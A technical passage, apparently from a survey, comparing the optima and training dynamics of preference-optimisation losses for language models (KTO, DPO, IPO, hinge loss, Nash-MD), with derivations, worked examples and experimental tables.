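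Ethayarajh and colleagues prove a related result for two responses, where a majority p prefers A. If the reference policy favours B strongly enough, the optimal DPO policy still gives B the higher probability. With p = 0.6, β = 1 and reference odds of three to one for B, B keeps a probability of 2/3. A KTO step with equal weights always raises A relative to B, and they conclude that KTO has the better worst case. But the theorem compares DPO's end point with the direction of one KTO step, and a DPO step from the reference policy also raises A relative to B. DPO stops once the difference in implicit reward matches the raters' odds, whereas KTO keeps raising A relative to B. The result also depends on equal weights, because with λ_D = 2 both responses' shares of the preferences exceed the threshold of one third, and KTO pushes both up. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that siding with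 the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* also argues for the loss on the grounds that its gradient vanishes for responses with an extreme implicit reward. If such a response is mislabeled, training avoids fitting the error. If the label is right and the response is just hard to learn, the policy may underfit, and the paper recommends a lower β and more passes over the data.

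### Cross-entropy on single labels

The all-or-nothing target comes from the term 1 − σ. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, used −log σ instead, which is the usual loss for a classifier that predicts thumbs-up or thumbs-down from the implicit reward. They prove that for any pair and any shift δ,

−log σ(R(y_w) − R(y_l)) < −log σ(R(y_w) − δ) − log σ(δ − R(y_l)).

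The product of 1 + e^(−(R(y_w) − δ)) and 1 + e^(R(y_l) − δ) equals 1 + e^(−(R(y_w) − R(y_l))), the quantity inside DPO's logarithm, plus two positive terms. The loss on single labels is therefore an upper bound on the DPO loss, and the bound is tightest when δ is halfway between the two rewards. In practice δ is a running average of the mean rewards of the two groups.

An upper bound on a loss can have its minimum at a different point from the loss itself. In the pair example at β = 1, with δ halfway between the rewards, cross-entropy is lowest when the odds of A are sixteen to one, while DPO's optimum is four to one. Cross-entropy still has a finite optimum, unlike KTO.

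Jung and colleagues also address the problem that, in real feedback, thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels come from different prompts. If a model writes well but codes badly, most thumbs-up labels will concern writing and most thumbs-down labels coding. They train a small classifier to tell the two sets of prompts apart and use its output to reweight the thumbs-down examples. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with plain cross-entropy won 12.2% of comparisons against GPT-3.5 Turbo, and adding the shift and the reweighting raised this to 16.2%. KTO failed to improve the same model on two of three such datasets. However, all methods used the same learning rate, and Ethayarajh and colleagues report that the best rate for KTO is usually two to ten times that for DPO.

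### The experiments of 2024

The first KTO experiments split each comparison into two separately labeled responses, so KTO and DPO learned from the same responses. After SFT, KTO was competitive with DPO on models from 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. Without SFT, KTO did better than DPO on all three Llama models, and the difference was significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. DPO's answers also became much longer without SFT, and some contained whole invented conversations.

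Ethayarajh and colleagues then trained a seven-billion-parameter model for one pass over UltraFeedback. The table gives its percentage accuracy on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks).

| Training | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 |
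| KTO with z₀ = 0 | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with −log σ | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO with a linear value function | 42.0 | 6.1 |

KTO still beat DPO on both tests when trained on only one response per prompt, which halves the data and removes every pair. Switching to −log σ removed most of KTO's advantage, which seems at odds with the good results of Jung and colleagues' cross-entropy loss. Scores were also sensitive to the weights, and accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard fell to 30.5% with λ_D = 0.5. KTO did worse than DPO on a multilingual question-answering test, scoring 31.2 against 36.5.

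In another test, a seven-billion-parameter Llama model trained with KTO still outperformed its DPO counterpart after up to 90% of the desirable examples were removed from its training data, with λ_D raised to compensate. Human raters compared responses from a KTO and a DPO version of Mistral with answers from the OpenAssistant dataset, in 214 comparisons per model. They preferred the KTO model's response 72.9% of the time and the DPO model's 62.1% of the time. With GPT-4 as the judge, the difference between the two models was not significant.

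### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Newer tests do not show a general advantage for either loss. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to summarise Reddit posts, then tested it on both Reddit posts and news articles. DPO won 89.9% of comparisons with human summaries on Reddit and 58.1% on news, while KTO won 81.1% and 51.1%. When training used a larger model's news summaries as the preferred responses, KTO did better on news, winning 83.0% of comparisons to DPO's 78.5%.

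KTO also did better on safety. The researchers trained OLMo-3-7B on responses about cybercrime, without SFT, and tested it on prompts about violence. A moderation tool passed 76.5% of the KTO model's responses and 58.1% of the DPO model's. For code, *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) reports nearly equal results for KTO and DPO, which differ by at most 0.012 on each of seven scores. Both losses used training data from the same pool of programs, labelled by whether they passed their tests.

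The source of the responses can matter more than the choice of loss. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) compared offline and online versions of DPO, KTO and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For online KTO, they sampled eight responses per prompt from the current policy, scored them with a reward model, and labelled the best one desirable and the worst undesirable. Online training raised win rates by a factor of 1.3 to 1.6 across the three methods.

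For DPO and KTO, the online version also replaced π_ref with the latest policy at the start of each round, so the comparison changes two things at once. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh then closed the gap using the old offline data, by updating π_ref during training and limiting how far each token's probability ratio could move. Most of the gain came from updating π_ref. The method needed responses that were already reasonably likely under the starting model. It also changes the objective, since the implicit reward then measures change from a recent policy rather than the original one.

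## Which policy each loss asks for when data are unlimited

"Equivalent" can mean that two losses have the same minimiser, so training to convergence gives the same policy, or that they have the same gradient, so training gives the same policy at every step. Calandriello and colleagues use the word in both senses. They call DPO equivalent to RLHF because the minimisers agree, and an online version of IPO equivalent to self-play because the expected updates agree. For losses on fixed data, we compare the minimisers first because they depend only on the preference function, the data policy μ and the reference policy.

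We assume unlimited data, so pairs appear exactly as often as μ implies and their labels split exactly as p does. The average loss over the dataset is then the population loss. We also assume that μ gives every response positive probability and that the policy can be any distribution, although real training meets neither condition.

### ΨPO

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues compare the methods through a general objective, Ψ-preference optimisation (ΨPO). For a non-decreasing function Ψ, the aim is to maximise

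E[Ψ(p(y ≻ y'))] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π and y' from μ.

The first term is an ordinary expected reward. The reward of y is g(y), the average of Ψ(p(y ≻ y')) over opponents y' from μ. The solution of the RLHF objective therefore carries over, and the best policy is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(g(y)/β).

For DPO, Ψ is the log-odds, Ψ(q) = log(q / (1 − q)). Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds of y beating y' are r(y) − r(y'), so g(y) is r(y) minus the average reward under μ. That average is the same for every response, so it cancels when the policy is normalised. The resulting policy is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), which is the RLHF policy and doesn't depend on μ. If Bradley-Terry doesn't hold, this derivation fails, and minimising the DPO loss and maximising the log-odds objective are different problems.

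For IPO, Ψ(q) = q, so g(y) is the win rate p(y ≻ μ) and the best policy is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(p(y ≻ μ)/β).

This requires no model of preferences. The IPO loss requires independent draws from μ, and the proof that the minimiser is unique also assumes that μ and π_ref give positive probability to the same responses.

### What DPO and IPO fit

The two minimisers are easier to compare through the conditions that hold at the minimum. Write s(y) for log(π(y) / π_ref(y)). Setting the derivative of the population IPO loss with respect to s(y) to zero gives

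E[½ + β(s(y) − s(y'))] = p(y ≻ μ), with y' drawn from μ.

The corresponding condition for DPO, which Calandriello and colleagues derive, is

E[σ(β(s(y) − s(y')))] = p(y ≻ μ).

In both IPO and DPO, a policy implies a preference probability for each pair of responses. This probability depends on the difference between the two responses' log-ratios of policy to reference probability, linearly in IPO and through the logistic function in DPO. When either loss is minimized, each response's implied win rate against μ equals its true win rate. DPO also matches the preference probability for every pair if Bradley-Terry holds, but otherwise it matches only the average win rates, as a fitted reward model does.

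In each condition, the left side is the same increasing function of s(y) for every response, so a response with a higher win rate against μ has a higher log-ratio. DPO and IPO therefore rank responses by log-ratio in the same order for any preference function, and differ only in the gaps between log-ratios. If the reference policy is uniform, both learned policies give the highest probability to the same response.

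An example in the IPO paper, with four responses and a uniform reference policy, seems to contradict this. The first response beats the second with probability 0.99 but loses to each of the other two with probability 0.75, while the fourth beats every other response with probability 0.75. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues report that at β = 0.1, IPO picks the fourth response and DPO picks the first. They attribute the difference to the lopsided 0.99 preference.

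Against a uniform draw, however, the fourth response has a win rate of 0.69 and the first 0.50. The exact DPO optimum also favours the fourth, by a log-ratio margin of about 0.85/β, so the reported difference must have another cause, such as an uneven sample of pairs. The worry about lopsided comparisons does apply to the log-odds version of ΨPO, where one extreme value can dominate an average. If the 0.99 were 0.9999, that version would favour the first response.

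When raters are nearly evenly split, the spacing differs by a roughly constant factor. The logistic curve has a slope of 1/4 at its centre and IPO's line has a slope of 1, so DPO needs about four times the margin to represent the same slight preference. DPO at temperature β therefore behaves like IPO at β/4. Tang and colleagues approximate each loss near the reference policy and get the same ratio, after adjusting for their different temperature scale. In Calandriello and colleagues' summarisation experiments, the best temperatures were 1 for IPO and 5 for DPO, which is close to the predicted ratio of four, although those experiments used online training.

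### IPO and the Borda count

In a Borda election, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns one point for every candidate placed below it. Suppose that raters have consistent rankings of K responses and that μ is uniform. If b(y) is the average number of points that a rater gives y, then

p(y ≻ μ) = (b(y) + ½) / K,

where the ½ comes from comparing y with itself. IPO therefore multiplies each reference probability by exp(b(y)/(Kβ)) and rescales. Since DPO orders the log-ratios in the same way, it also follows the Borda ranking.

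The Borda winner can differ from the majority winner. If three of five raters rank the responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, then A beats each of the others by three votes to two. A is therefore the Condorcet winner, the candidate that wins every head-to-head vote. But B earns seven Borda points, A six and C two. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, IPO gives B a probability of 0.65 and A only 0.33. B gains from the presence of C because all five raters prefer B to C.

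How much B gains depends on how often C appears in the data. If C makes up less than a fifth of the responses, A has the higher win rate and comes first, even though the raters' preferences are unchanged. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that for every fixed data policy μ, there are preferences with a Condorcet winner that IPO fails to rank first. They also prove that for any preferences with a Condorcet winner, some μ makes IPO rank it first. Their construction gives more weight to the responses that raters prefer, and a developer would have to learn a good deal about the preferences before choosing such a μ.

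The order stays the same for every μ if preferences are strongly transitive, meaning that whenever A ranks above B and B above C, the majority for A over C is at least as large as the majorities for A over B and for B over C. Bradley-Terry preferences always have this property. The five raters' preferences do not, because only 60% of the raters prefer A to C while all of them prefer B to C.

Even when μ cannot change the order in which IPO ranks the responses, it still affects how far apart IPO places them. Suppose Bradley-Terry holds, with odds of four to one for A over B and for B over C. If nearly all the data consist of A and B, IPO's margin between A and B is 0.30/β. If nearly all the data consist of C, the margin is 0.14/β, because A and B both beat C most of the time and their win rates are similar. DPO's margin is 1.39/β in either case. Chen and colleagues show that, under a further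 condition on the preferences, moving the data towards better responses always widens IPO's margins.

DPO therefore has a practical advantage when Bradley-Terry is roughly right, because its optimum does not depend on where the responses came from. This independence is no longer guaranteed when Bradley-Terry is wrong. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that pooling comparisons from many raters does not yield a neutral human preference. The fitted score depends on the sampling scheme, the model of the labels and the loss. DPO has the same dependence because it still fits a reward, only implicitly.

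### Margins for two responses

In the pair example, where 80% of raters prefer A to B, DPO's optimal margin ρ of A over B is log 4 / β, or 1.386/β. In IPO, the target margin is 0.5/β for 80% of the labels and −0.5/β for the other 20%, so the optimal margin is the weighted average, 0.3/β.

The normalised hinge loss has its minimum at the kink, ρ = 1/β. While βρ is between −1 and 1, raising it by one unit lowers the loss by 1 on each label that favours A and raises it by 1 on each label that favours B, which gives a net slope of −0.6. Above 1, the labels for A contribute nothing and those for B give a slope of 0.2. The minimum would be at the same point for any majority for A short of unanimity.

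The table gives the optimal margins in units of 1/β.

| Share preferring A | DPO | IPO | Normalised hinge (SLiC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.30 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.49 | 1 |
| 1 | unbounded | 0.50 | any value from 1 up |

At β = 1 and with a share of 0.8, the probability of A is 0.80 for DPO, 0.57 for IPO and 0.73 for the hinge loss. KTO with equal weights would put all the probability on A.

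Because the hinge loss ignores the size of a majority, it can also lose information about order when there are more than two responses. Suppose μ is uniform over A, B and C, Bradley-Terry holds, and the odds are 1.5 to one for A over B and for B over C. Minimising the loss on each of those pairs alone would require a margin of 1/β for both, which would put 2/β between A and C. But once the margin between A and C exceeds 1/β, widening it raises the total loss, because the 31% of raters who prefer C to A add more to the loss than the other two pairs subtract. The population loss is therefore lowest when that margin is exactly 1/β, and it is the same wherever B lies between A and C. One minimiser raises the probabilities of A and B by the same factor, although 60% of raters prefer A to B.

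### Deterministic preferences

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed IPO for the case in the last row of the table, where everyone prefers A. In that case, DPO keeps widening the margin, and a larger β only slows it down. In ΨPO terms, the log-odds have no upper limit. Going from a preference of 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much reward as going from 0.5 to 0.91, so near-unanimous comparisons can outweigh the penalty for almost any departure from the reference policy. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) likewise explains that DPO's implicit reward is unbounded and can dominate the KL term.

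IPO's reward is a probability, so it lies between 0 and 1, and the log-ratios of any two responses differ by at most 1/β at the optimum. At β = 1, the odds between two responses can change by a factor of at most 2.72 from their value under the reference. A developer can therefore always keep the policy near the reference by raising β.

RLHF has the same problem in theory, since the Bradley-Terry model can only represent a unanimous preference with an infinite difference in reward. In practice, developers regularise the reward model, so it underfits and gives finite scores. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting keeps the RLHF policy close to the reference policy, and that DPO loses this benefit because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

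Real raters seldom all agree, but a few labels can easily make them look unanimous. A pair with one label always has an observed preference of 0 or 1. Even with three, if 80% of raters prefer A, there is a 51% chance that all three labels favour A.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues simulated an extreme version with 1,000 equally good responses and 1,000 random comparisons. The correct policy is uniform, but some responses won every comparison they appeared in and many lost every one. DPO concentrated probability on a few of the winners and lowered the probabilities of some losers to about e^(−57). Raising β barely helped DPO, while IPO came close to the uniform policy. In a smaller version with 100 responses, both losses approached the correct policy as comparisons accumulated, and IPO needed far fewer of them.

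### A disputed condition on the reference policy

In most accounts, DPO and RLHF have the same optimum under Bradley-Terry whatever the reference policy. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, dispute this. Their main theorem says that the two methods optimise equivalent objectives if and only if, for every labelled pair,

log(π_ref(y_w) / π_ref(y_l)) > −(r(y_w) − r(y_l)) / β.

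The condition means the RLHF-optimal policy gives the human-preferred response the higher probability. It fails when the reference policy gives the other response so much more probability that the reward does not reverse the order.

The pair example is a quick test. Let the reference policy favour B by ten to one, with β = 1. The reward multiplies the odds of A by four, so the RLHF-optimal policy still favours B by 2.5 to one and the condition fails. DPO's expected loss is

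0.8 log(1 + e^(−ρ)) + 0.2 log(1 + e^ρ),

which has its minimum at ρ = log 4 for any reference policy. This also multiplies the odds of A by four and leaves B ahead by 2.5 to one. DPO and RLHF agree in a case where the theorem says that they should not.

The error is in the proof that the condition is necessary. Yang and colleagues start from the RLHF-optimal policy, make y_w slightly more likely relative to y_l, and observe that the DPO loss on the pair falls. They count only labels in which y_w won. Under Bradley-Terry, some raters choose y_l, and the loss on their labels rises. With Δ = r(y_w) − r(y_l), the two effects are in proportion to

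σ(Δ) σ(−Δ) and σ(−Δ) σ(Δ),

where the first factor in each product is the share of labels and the second is the strength of DPO's push. They cancel exactly, so the RLHF-optimal policy is also the minimiser of the DPO loss.

This step of the proof never uses the assumption that the condition fails. If the step were valid, it would show that DPO and RLHF also disagree for good reference policies. That would contradict the other half of the theorem, whose proof relies on labels in Bradley-Terry proportions.

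With one fixed winner per pair, DPO's optimal margin is infinite, as a clarification in the paper's appendix states. This is the problem of deterministic preferences again, and it arises under every reference policy. RLHF would share it if its reward model were fitted to the same labels without regularisation. DPO and RLHF differ here only when DPO trains on one-sided labels and RLHF receives the true, finite rewards. The clarification also acknowledges that the substitution behind DPO is valid whichever response the optimal policy favours.

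The paper is correct on a narrower claim, that the optimal policy can favour a response that most raters reject. DPO and RLHF both have this weakness, and *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* proves that IPO does too. Yang and colleagues estimate that it affects 45.5% of the pairs in a dataset for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. That figure is doubtful because the reward differences behind it average only 0.02. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a difference of 0.02 would mean that raters choose the winner about 50.5% of the time, so the scores are probably on some other scale.

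Their proposed remedy, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), adds a margin to the DPO loss so that the winner's probability has to rise further relative to the loser's. They tested it after deliberately weakening the reference policy by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20% of the data. CPO then reached a length-controlled win rate of 27.6% on AlpacaEval 2, where another model judges the answers, compared with 17.2% for DPO. A margin seems to help when the reference policy is poor. But none of the experiments trained a policy with RLHF, so they cannot show that DPO and RLHF have different optima.

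## The preference game and Nash mirror descent

IPO rewards a response for beating responses from the data policy μ, so changing μ can change which response ranks first. Munos and colleagues removed this dependence by replacing μ with an opposing policy that is also optimized to win. They call this Nash learning from human feedback, after the Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

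### The game and its regularised form

In the preference game, two players each choose a policy, π and π'. Each policy produces a response, a random rater picks the better one, and the first player's payoff is the probability of winning:

p(π ≻ π') = E[p(y ≻ y')], with y drawn from π and y' from π'.

The second player receives 1 − p(π ≻ π'), so one player's gain is the other's loss. Both choose from the same set of policies. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, such a game has an equilibrium in which both players use the same policy and each wins half the time. Neither can gain by switching, so the equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy.

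In the pair example, the equilibrium policy always answers A. The cycle example works like rock, paper, scissors, and its equilibrium is the uniform policy, against which every response wins half the time.

Munos and colleagues add KL penalties, as in RLHF, partly so that a developer can stay close to a policy known to be safe. The regularised payoff is

V(π, π') = p(π ≻ π') − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β KL(π' ‖ π_ref).

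The first player can't affect the last term. It is there so that the two players' payoffs still add up to 1.

Against a fixed opponent π', this is the RLHF objective with p(y ≻ π') as the reward. The best response is therefore

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(p(y ≻ π')/β).

At equilibrium both players use a best response to each other, and since they use the same policy,

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(p(y ≻ π)/β).

The policy now appears on both sides of the equation, so we have to solve for it. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, write the equation in terms of logits, which are log-probabilities up to a constant. The equilibrium logits equal the reference logits plus each response's win rate divided by β. The paper calls the solution a quantal response equilibrium, a term from economics for an equilibrium between players who choose better options more often but not always.

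A solution exists because each player's payoff is concave in their own policy and convex in the opponent's, which is what the general minimax theorem requires. Uniqueness follows from a cancellation. Suppose π₁ and π₂ are best responses to each other. Then, for every response y,

log π₁(y) − log π₂(y) = [p(y ≻ π₂) − p(y ≻ π₁)]/β + constant.

Multiply both sides by π₁(y) − π₂(y) and sum over y. The left side becomes KL(π₁ ‖ π₂) + KL(π₂ ‖ π₁). The constant disappears because both policies sum to one, and the right side becomes

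[p(π₁ ≻ π₂) − ½ − ½ + p(π₂ ≻ π₁)]/β = 0.

Both divergences must then be zero, so the players use the same policy. The same steps show that the divergences are zero when π₁ and π₂ are any two equilibrium policies, each a best response to itself, so there is only one equilibrium for each β > 0.

The penalties weaken the win-rate guarantee. The regularised equilibrium wins at least half the time against any policy whose KL divergence from π_ref is no larger than its own, but a policy further from π_ref may beat it.

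### Best response to a dataset, or to itself

The equilibrium has the same formula as IPO's optimum, with μ replaced by π. With two responses, this replacement doesn't change the solution, because A's win rate exceeds B's by p(A ≻ B) − ½ against any opponent. This difference is 0.3 in the pair example, so IPO and the game both give a log-ratio margin of 0.3/β, regardless of the data policy.

With three responses, offline IPO's solution and the equilibrium can differ. In the cycle example with β = 0.1, if half the responses in the dataset are A, a quarter are B and a quarter are C, the win rates against this mixture are 0.5 for A, 0.425 for B and 0.575 for C. C does best because it beats A, the most common response. Offline IPO therefore gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.28, 0.13 and 0.59, while the equilibrium is still uniform.

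The IPO policy wins 53% of comparisons with the dataset, as intended. But an opponent who always answers B beats it 59% of the time, because B beats C. No opponent can win more than half the time against the uniform policy.

In this example, collecting new responses from the trained policy and running IPO again with the same π_ref makes things worse. The most likely response changes from C to B, then to A, then back to C, and by the fifth round the policy gives C a probability of 0.91. Each new policy beats the previous one but has a new weakness. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024) also describes this greedy procedure as unstable. A larger penalty would help. In this example, repeated best responses that start near the uniform policy converge if β is above about 0.17.

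### Mirror descent for probabilities

A gentler method moves only part of the way to the best response. Mirror descent looks for a policy with a higher payoff but charges for KL divergence from the current policy π_t. For fixed payoffs g(y), it chooses the π that maximises

η Σ π(y) g(y) − KL(π ‖ π_t).

This is the RLHF problem again, with π_t as the reference policy and 1/η as the temperature. The solution is π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp(η g(y)), so mirror descent adds η times the payoffs to the log-probabilities and renormalises. Probabilities stay positive, and a response gains relative to one with a lower payoff by a factor that depends on η and the difference in their payoffs, but not on how common either response is.

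In the regularised game, the payoff from putting slightly more probability on y, against a frozen copy of the current policy, is p(y ≻ π) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), up to a constant. The update becomes

log π ← (1 − ηβ) log π + ηβ log π_ref + η p(y ≻ π),

followed by renormalisation. The first two terms pull the policy a fraction ηβ of the way back to the reference policy, and the last favours responses that beat the current policy. If ηβ = 1, the old policy drops out of the first term and the update is a full best response, which explains why repeated IPO was unstable.

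Suppose the current policy in the cycle example gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, with η = 1 and β = 0.1. The win rates against it are 0.5, 0.38 and 0.62. The pull towards the uniform reference multiplies each old log-probability by 0.9, and the full calculation is:

| Response | 0.9 × log π | Win rate | Sum | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.460 | 0.50 | 0.040 | 0.57 |
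| B | −1.448 | 0.38 | −1.068 | 0.19 |
| C | −1.448 | 0.62 | −0.828 | 0.24 |

The table omits log π_ref because it is the same for every response here. The policy has moved towards the uniform equilibrium, but not directly, since C has gained and B has lost although both started at 0.2. If the steps continue, the policy spirals inwards, with C's share growing until B, which beats C, becomes the better answer.

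The maximum step size η depends on β. In a linear approximation near the uniform policy with β = 0.1, the iterates spiral inward when η is below 5 and outward when η is above 5.

### Why play without a penalty circles

If β = 0, nothing pulls the policy inwards. To see this, measure the distance to the uniform equilibrium u by KL(u ‖ π). In the limit of very small steps, log π(y) changes at the rate p(y ≻ π) − ½. The distance then changes at the rate

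−[p(u ≻ π) − ½].

In the cycle example, the uniform policy wins exactly half the time against every opponent, so the rate is zero. The policy being trained moves around the equilibrium at a constant KL divergence, even though its updates always raise its win rate against its current version.

Finite steps make the policy drift away from uniform. Renormalisation subtracts log E[exp(η p(y ≻ π))] from every log-probability, with y drawn from π. By Jensen's inequality, this is at least η/2, which is the average increase in log-probability under the uniform policy before renormalisation. The distance therefore grows at every step unless all the responses that π can produce have the same win rate. For example, starting from (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) with η = 1, the distance rises from 0.145 to 0.147, while the step with β = 0.1 above lowered it to 0.120.

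The average of the policies across iterations approaches the equilibrium if the steps are small enough. Game theorists have long relied on such averages, but for a language model this would mean storing the weights of many past versions and choosing one at random for each answer. Developers therefore want last-iterate convergence, in which the final policy itself reaches the equilibrium.

### Nash-MD

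Munos and colleagues obtained last-iterate convergence by changing the opponent. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, first forms a geometric mixture m of the current policy and the reference policy:

m(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1 − ηβ) π_ref(y)^(ηβ).

It then takes a mirror-descent step from m, using win rates against m:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ m(y) exp(η p(y ≻ m)).

In logarithms, this is the previous update with p(y ≻ m) in place of p(y ≻ π). The opponent m is the current policy moved slightly back towards the reference. For the policy (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), the mixture is about (0.573, 0.213, 0.213). The win rates of B and C against it are 0.39 and 0.61, a little closer together than before. The new policy is (0.572, 0.191, 0.237), while ordinary mirror descent gives (0.572, 0.189, 0.240).

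Let π_eq be the regularised equilibrium. The convergence theorem for Nash-MD states that, at every step,

KL(π_eq ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ηβ) KL(π_eq ‖ π_t) + 2η².

The first term shrinks the old distance by a fixed fraction, and the second is the error from taking a step of finite size. With a constant η, the bound levels off at 2η/β. With steps that shrink as η_t = 2/(β(t + 2)), it goes to zero:

KL(π_eq ‖ π_T) ≤ 8/(β²(T + 1)).

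The proof combines two inequalities. Mixing with the reference policy gives

KL(π_eq ‖ m) ≤ (1 − ηβ) KL(π_eq ‖ π_t) + ηβ [KL(π_eq ‖ π_ref) − KL(m ‖ π_ref)],

and a standard bound for a mirror-descent step gives

KL(π_eq ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ KL(π_eq ‖ m) + η [½ − p(π_eq ≻ m)] + 2η².

When we add the two inequalities, the terms in square brackets combine to η[½ − V(π_eq, m)]. This cannot be positive, because the equilibrium policy has a regularised payoff of at least one half against any opponent, so we can drop it and keep only the terms in the theorem. The opponent has to be m because the penalty in the first inequality is for m. If the opponent were π_t, the win rate and the penalty would belong to different policies and wouldn't add up to a payoff of the game.

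The theorem assumes exact win rates and a policy that can represent any distribution. Its constant is also large. At β = 0.1 the bound is 800/(T + 1), so it guarantees a divergence below 0.1 only after about 8,000 steps. The first step has ηβ = 1, so m equals π_ref and the new policy is IPO's optimum for data from π_ref. In this sense, offline IPO is the first step of Nash-MD, and the later steps correct it.

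Last-iterate convergence is also possible without changing the opponent. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) proves it for a mirror-descent algorithm with a carefully chosen step size.

### Nash-MD-PG

For a language model, nobody can list every response and update its probability. Munos and colleagues therefore also give a policy-gradient version, Nash-MD-PG. At each step it draws a response y from the current policy π and an opponent's response y' from the mixture

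π'(y') ∝ π(y')^(1 − α) π_ref(y')^α,

asks a preference model to compare them, and moves the parameters in the direction

∇ log π(y) · (p(y ≻ y') − ½ − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))).

If y's win rate exceeds ½ by more than the penalty, its probability rises. Subtracting ½ leaves the average gradient unchanged but makes it less noisy. The gradient directly adjusts only the probability of y, and the opponent's response is used only for comparison.

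The mixing weight α replaces ηβ, and the developer can set it freely. At α = 0 the opponent is the current policy, which is self-play. Calandriello and colleagues proved that an online version of IPO makes the same expected update. At α = 1 the opponent is always the reference policy, so the training target is a best response to π_ref.

The convergence theorem for Nash-MD does not cover Nash-MD-PG, which takes a single gradient step rather than solving a maximisation problem exactly, and only approximates the mixture. Exact sampling from a geometric mixture of whole responses is impractical because it requires a normalising constant over all possible responses. Nash-MD-PG instead averages the two models' logits for each next token, with weights 1 − α and α.

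Mixing two models token by token can give a different result from mixing their probabilities for whole responses. Suppose both models open with "Yes" or "No" equally often. After "Yes" they continue identically, but after "No" one model chooses between two continuations with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the other with 0.1 and 0.9. With α = ½, the token-level mixture opens with "Yes" with probability 0.5. The mixture of whole responses opens with "Yes" with probability 0.625, because a geometric mixture favours responses to which both models give high probability. Munos and colleagues leave the effect of this difference to future work.

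They tested Nash-MD-PG on summaries of Reddit posts. They varied the opponent's mixture between runs, trained with a three-billion-parameter preference model, and used PaLM 2 Large, a much larger language model, to judge the results. The table gives each policy's win rate as a percentage. The SFT model is both the starting point and π_ref.

| Mixing weight α | Against SFT | Against RLHF | Against self-play |
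|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 98.3 | 48.9 | 50.0 |
| 0.125 | 98.2 | 59.8 | 59.2 |
| 0.25 | 98.9 | 51.9 | 50.4 |
| 0.375 | 98.7 | 56.1 | 54.5 |
| 0.5 | 98.5 | 50.1 | 49.9 |
| 0.625 | 98.2 | 43.6 | 45.1 |
| 0.75 | 96.5 | 28.4 | 31.0 |
| 1 (best response to SFT) | 94.3 | 14.8 | 21.1 |

Mixing helped in small amounts but hurt in large ones. The dip at 0.25 is larger than the sampling error of about two percentage points, so differences between training runs probably explain part of the pattern. Munos and colleagues did not tune the methods individually and do not present the experiment as evidence that the game outperforms RLHF.

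Oddly, the policy in the last row, which was trained specifically to beat the SFT model, did so less often than any other. Munos and colleagues suggest that it overfitted to the preference model. But it also came last against SFT when the comparison used the training preference model and included the KL penalties, scoring 0.933 compared with 0.981 for self-play. An overfitted policy should have done well on that measure. A simpler explanation is that an opponent that nearly always loses provides little information about how to improve.

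### The case for the equilibrium

The guarantee of winning at least half the time is a reason to aim for the equilibrium even when preferences are not cyclic. That guarantee also holds whichever policy generated the comparisons, because a preference model estimates each pair's probability separately. With enough data, its estimate for one pair doesn't depend on how often other responses appeared. A developer can keep the same model through several rounds of training and add new comparisons to it, whereas a Bradley-Terry reward model may need refitting as the responses change.

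Munos and colleagues also show that maximizing reward and maximizing win rate can favor different policies even when Bradley-Terry holds exactly. In one example, three responses have rewards of 0, log 9 and log 2, and the policy must produce the first response twice as often as the second. Mixing the first two in that proportion gives an average reward of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for always giving the third. Yet the third response beats the mixture 50.5% of the time, because the second response's high reward raises the mixture's average reward more than it raises the mixture's chance of winning. A strong KL penalty can have a similar effect to the constraint in this example.

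*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives a different argument, based on social choice theory. It shows that the equilibrium without KL penalties is a maximal lottery, a voting rule from the 1960s. The rule returns a probability distribution over candidates, chosen so that voters, on average, prefer no other distribution to it. The lottery always picks a candidate who wins every head-to-head vote, but if there is none because voters' preferences form a cycle, it spreads the probability over several candidates. The rule is also clone-consistent: adding near-copies of one candidate doesn't change the other candidates' chances. This is useful for language models because they can express one answer in many ways.

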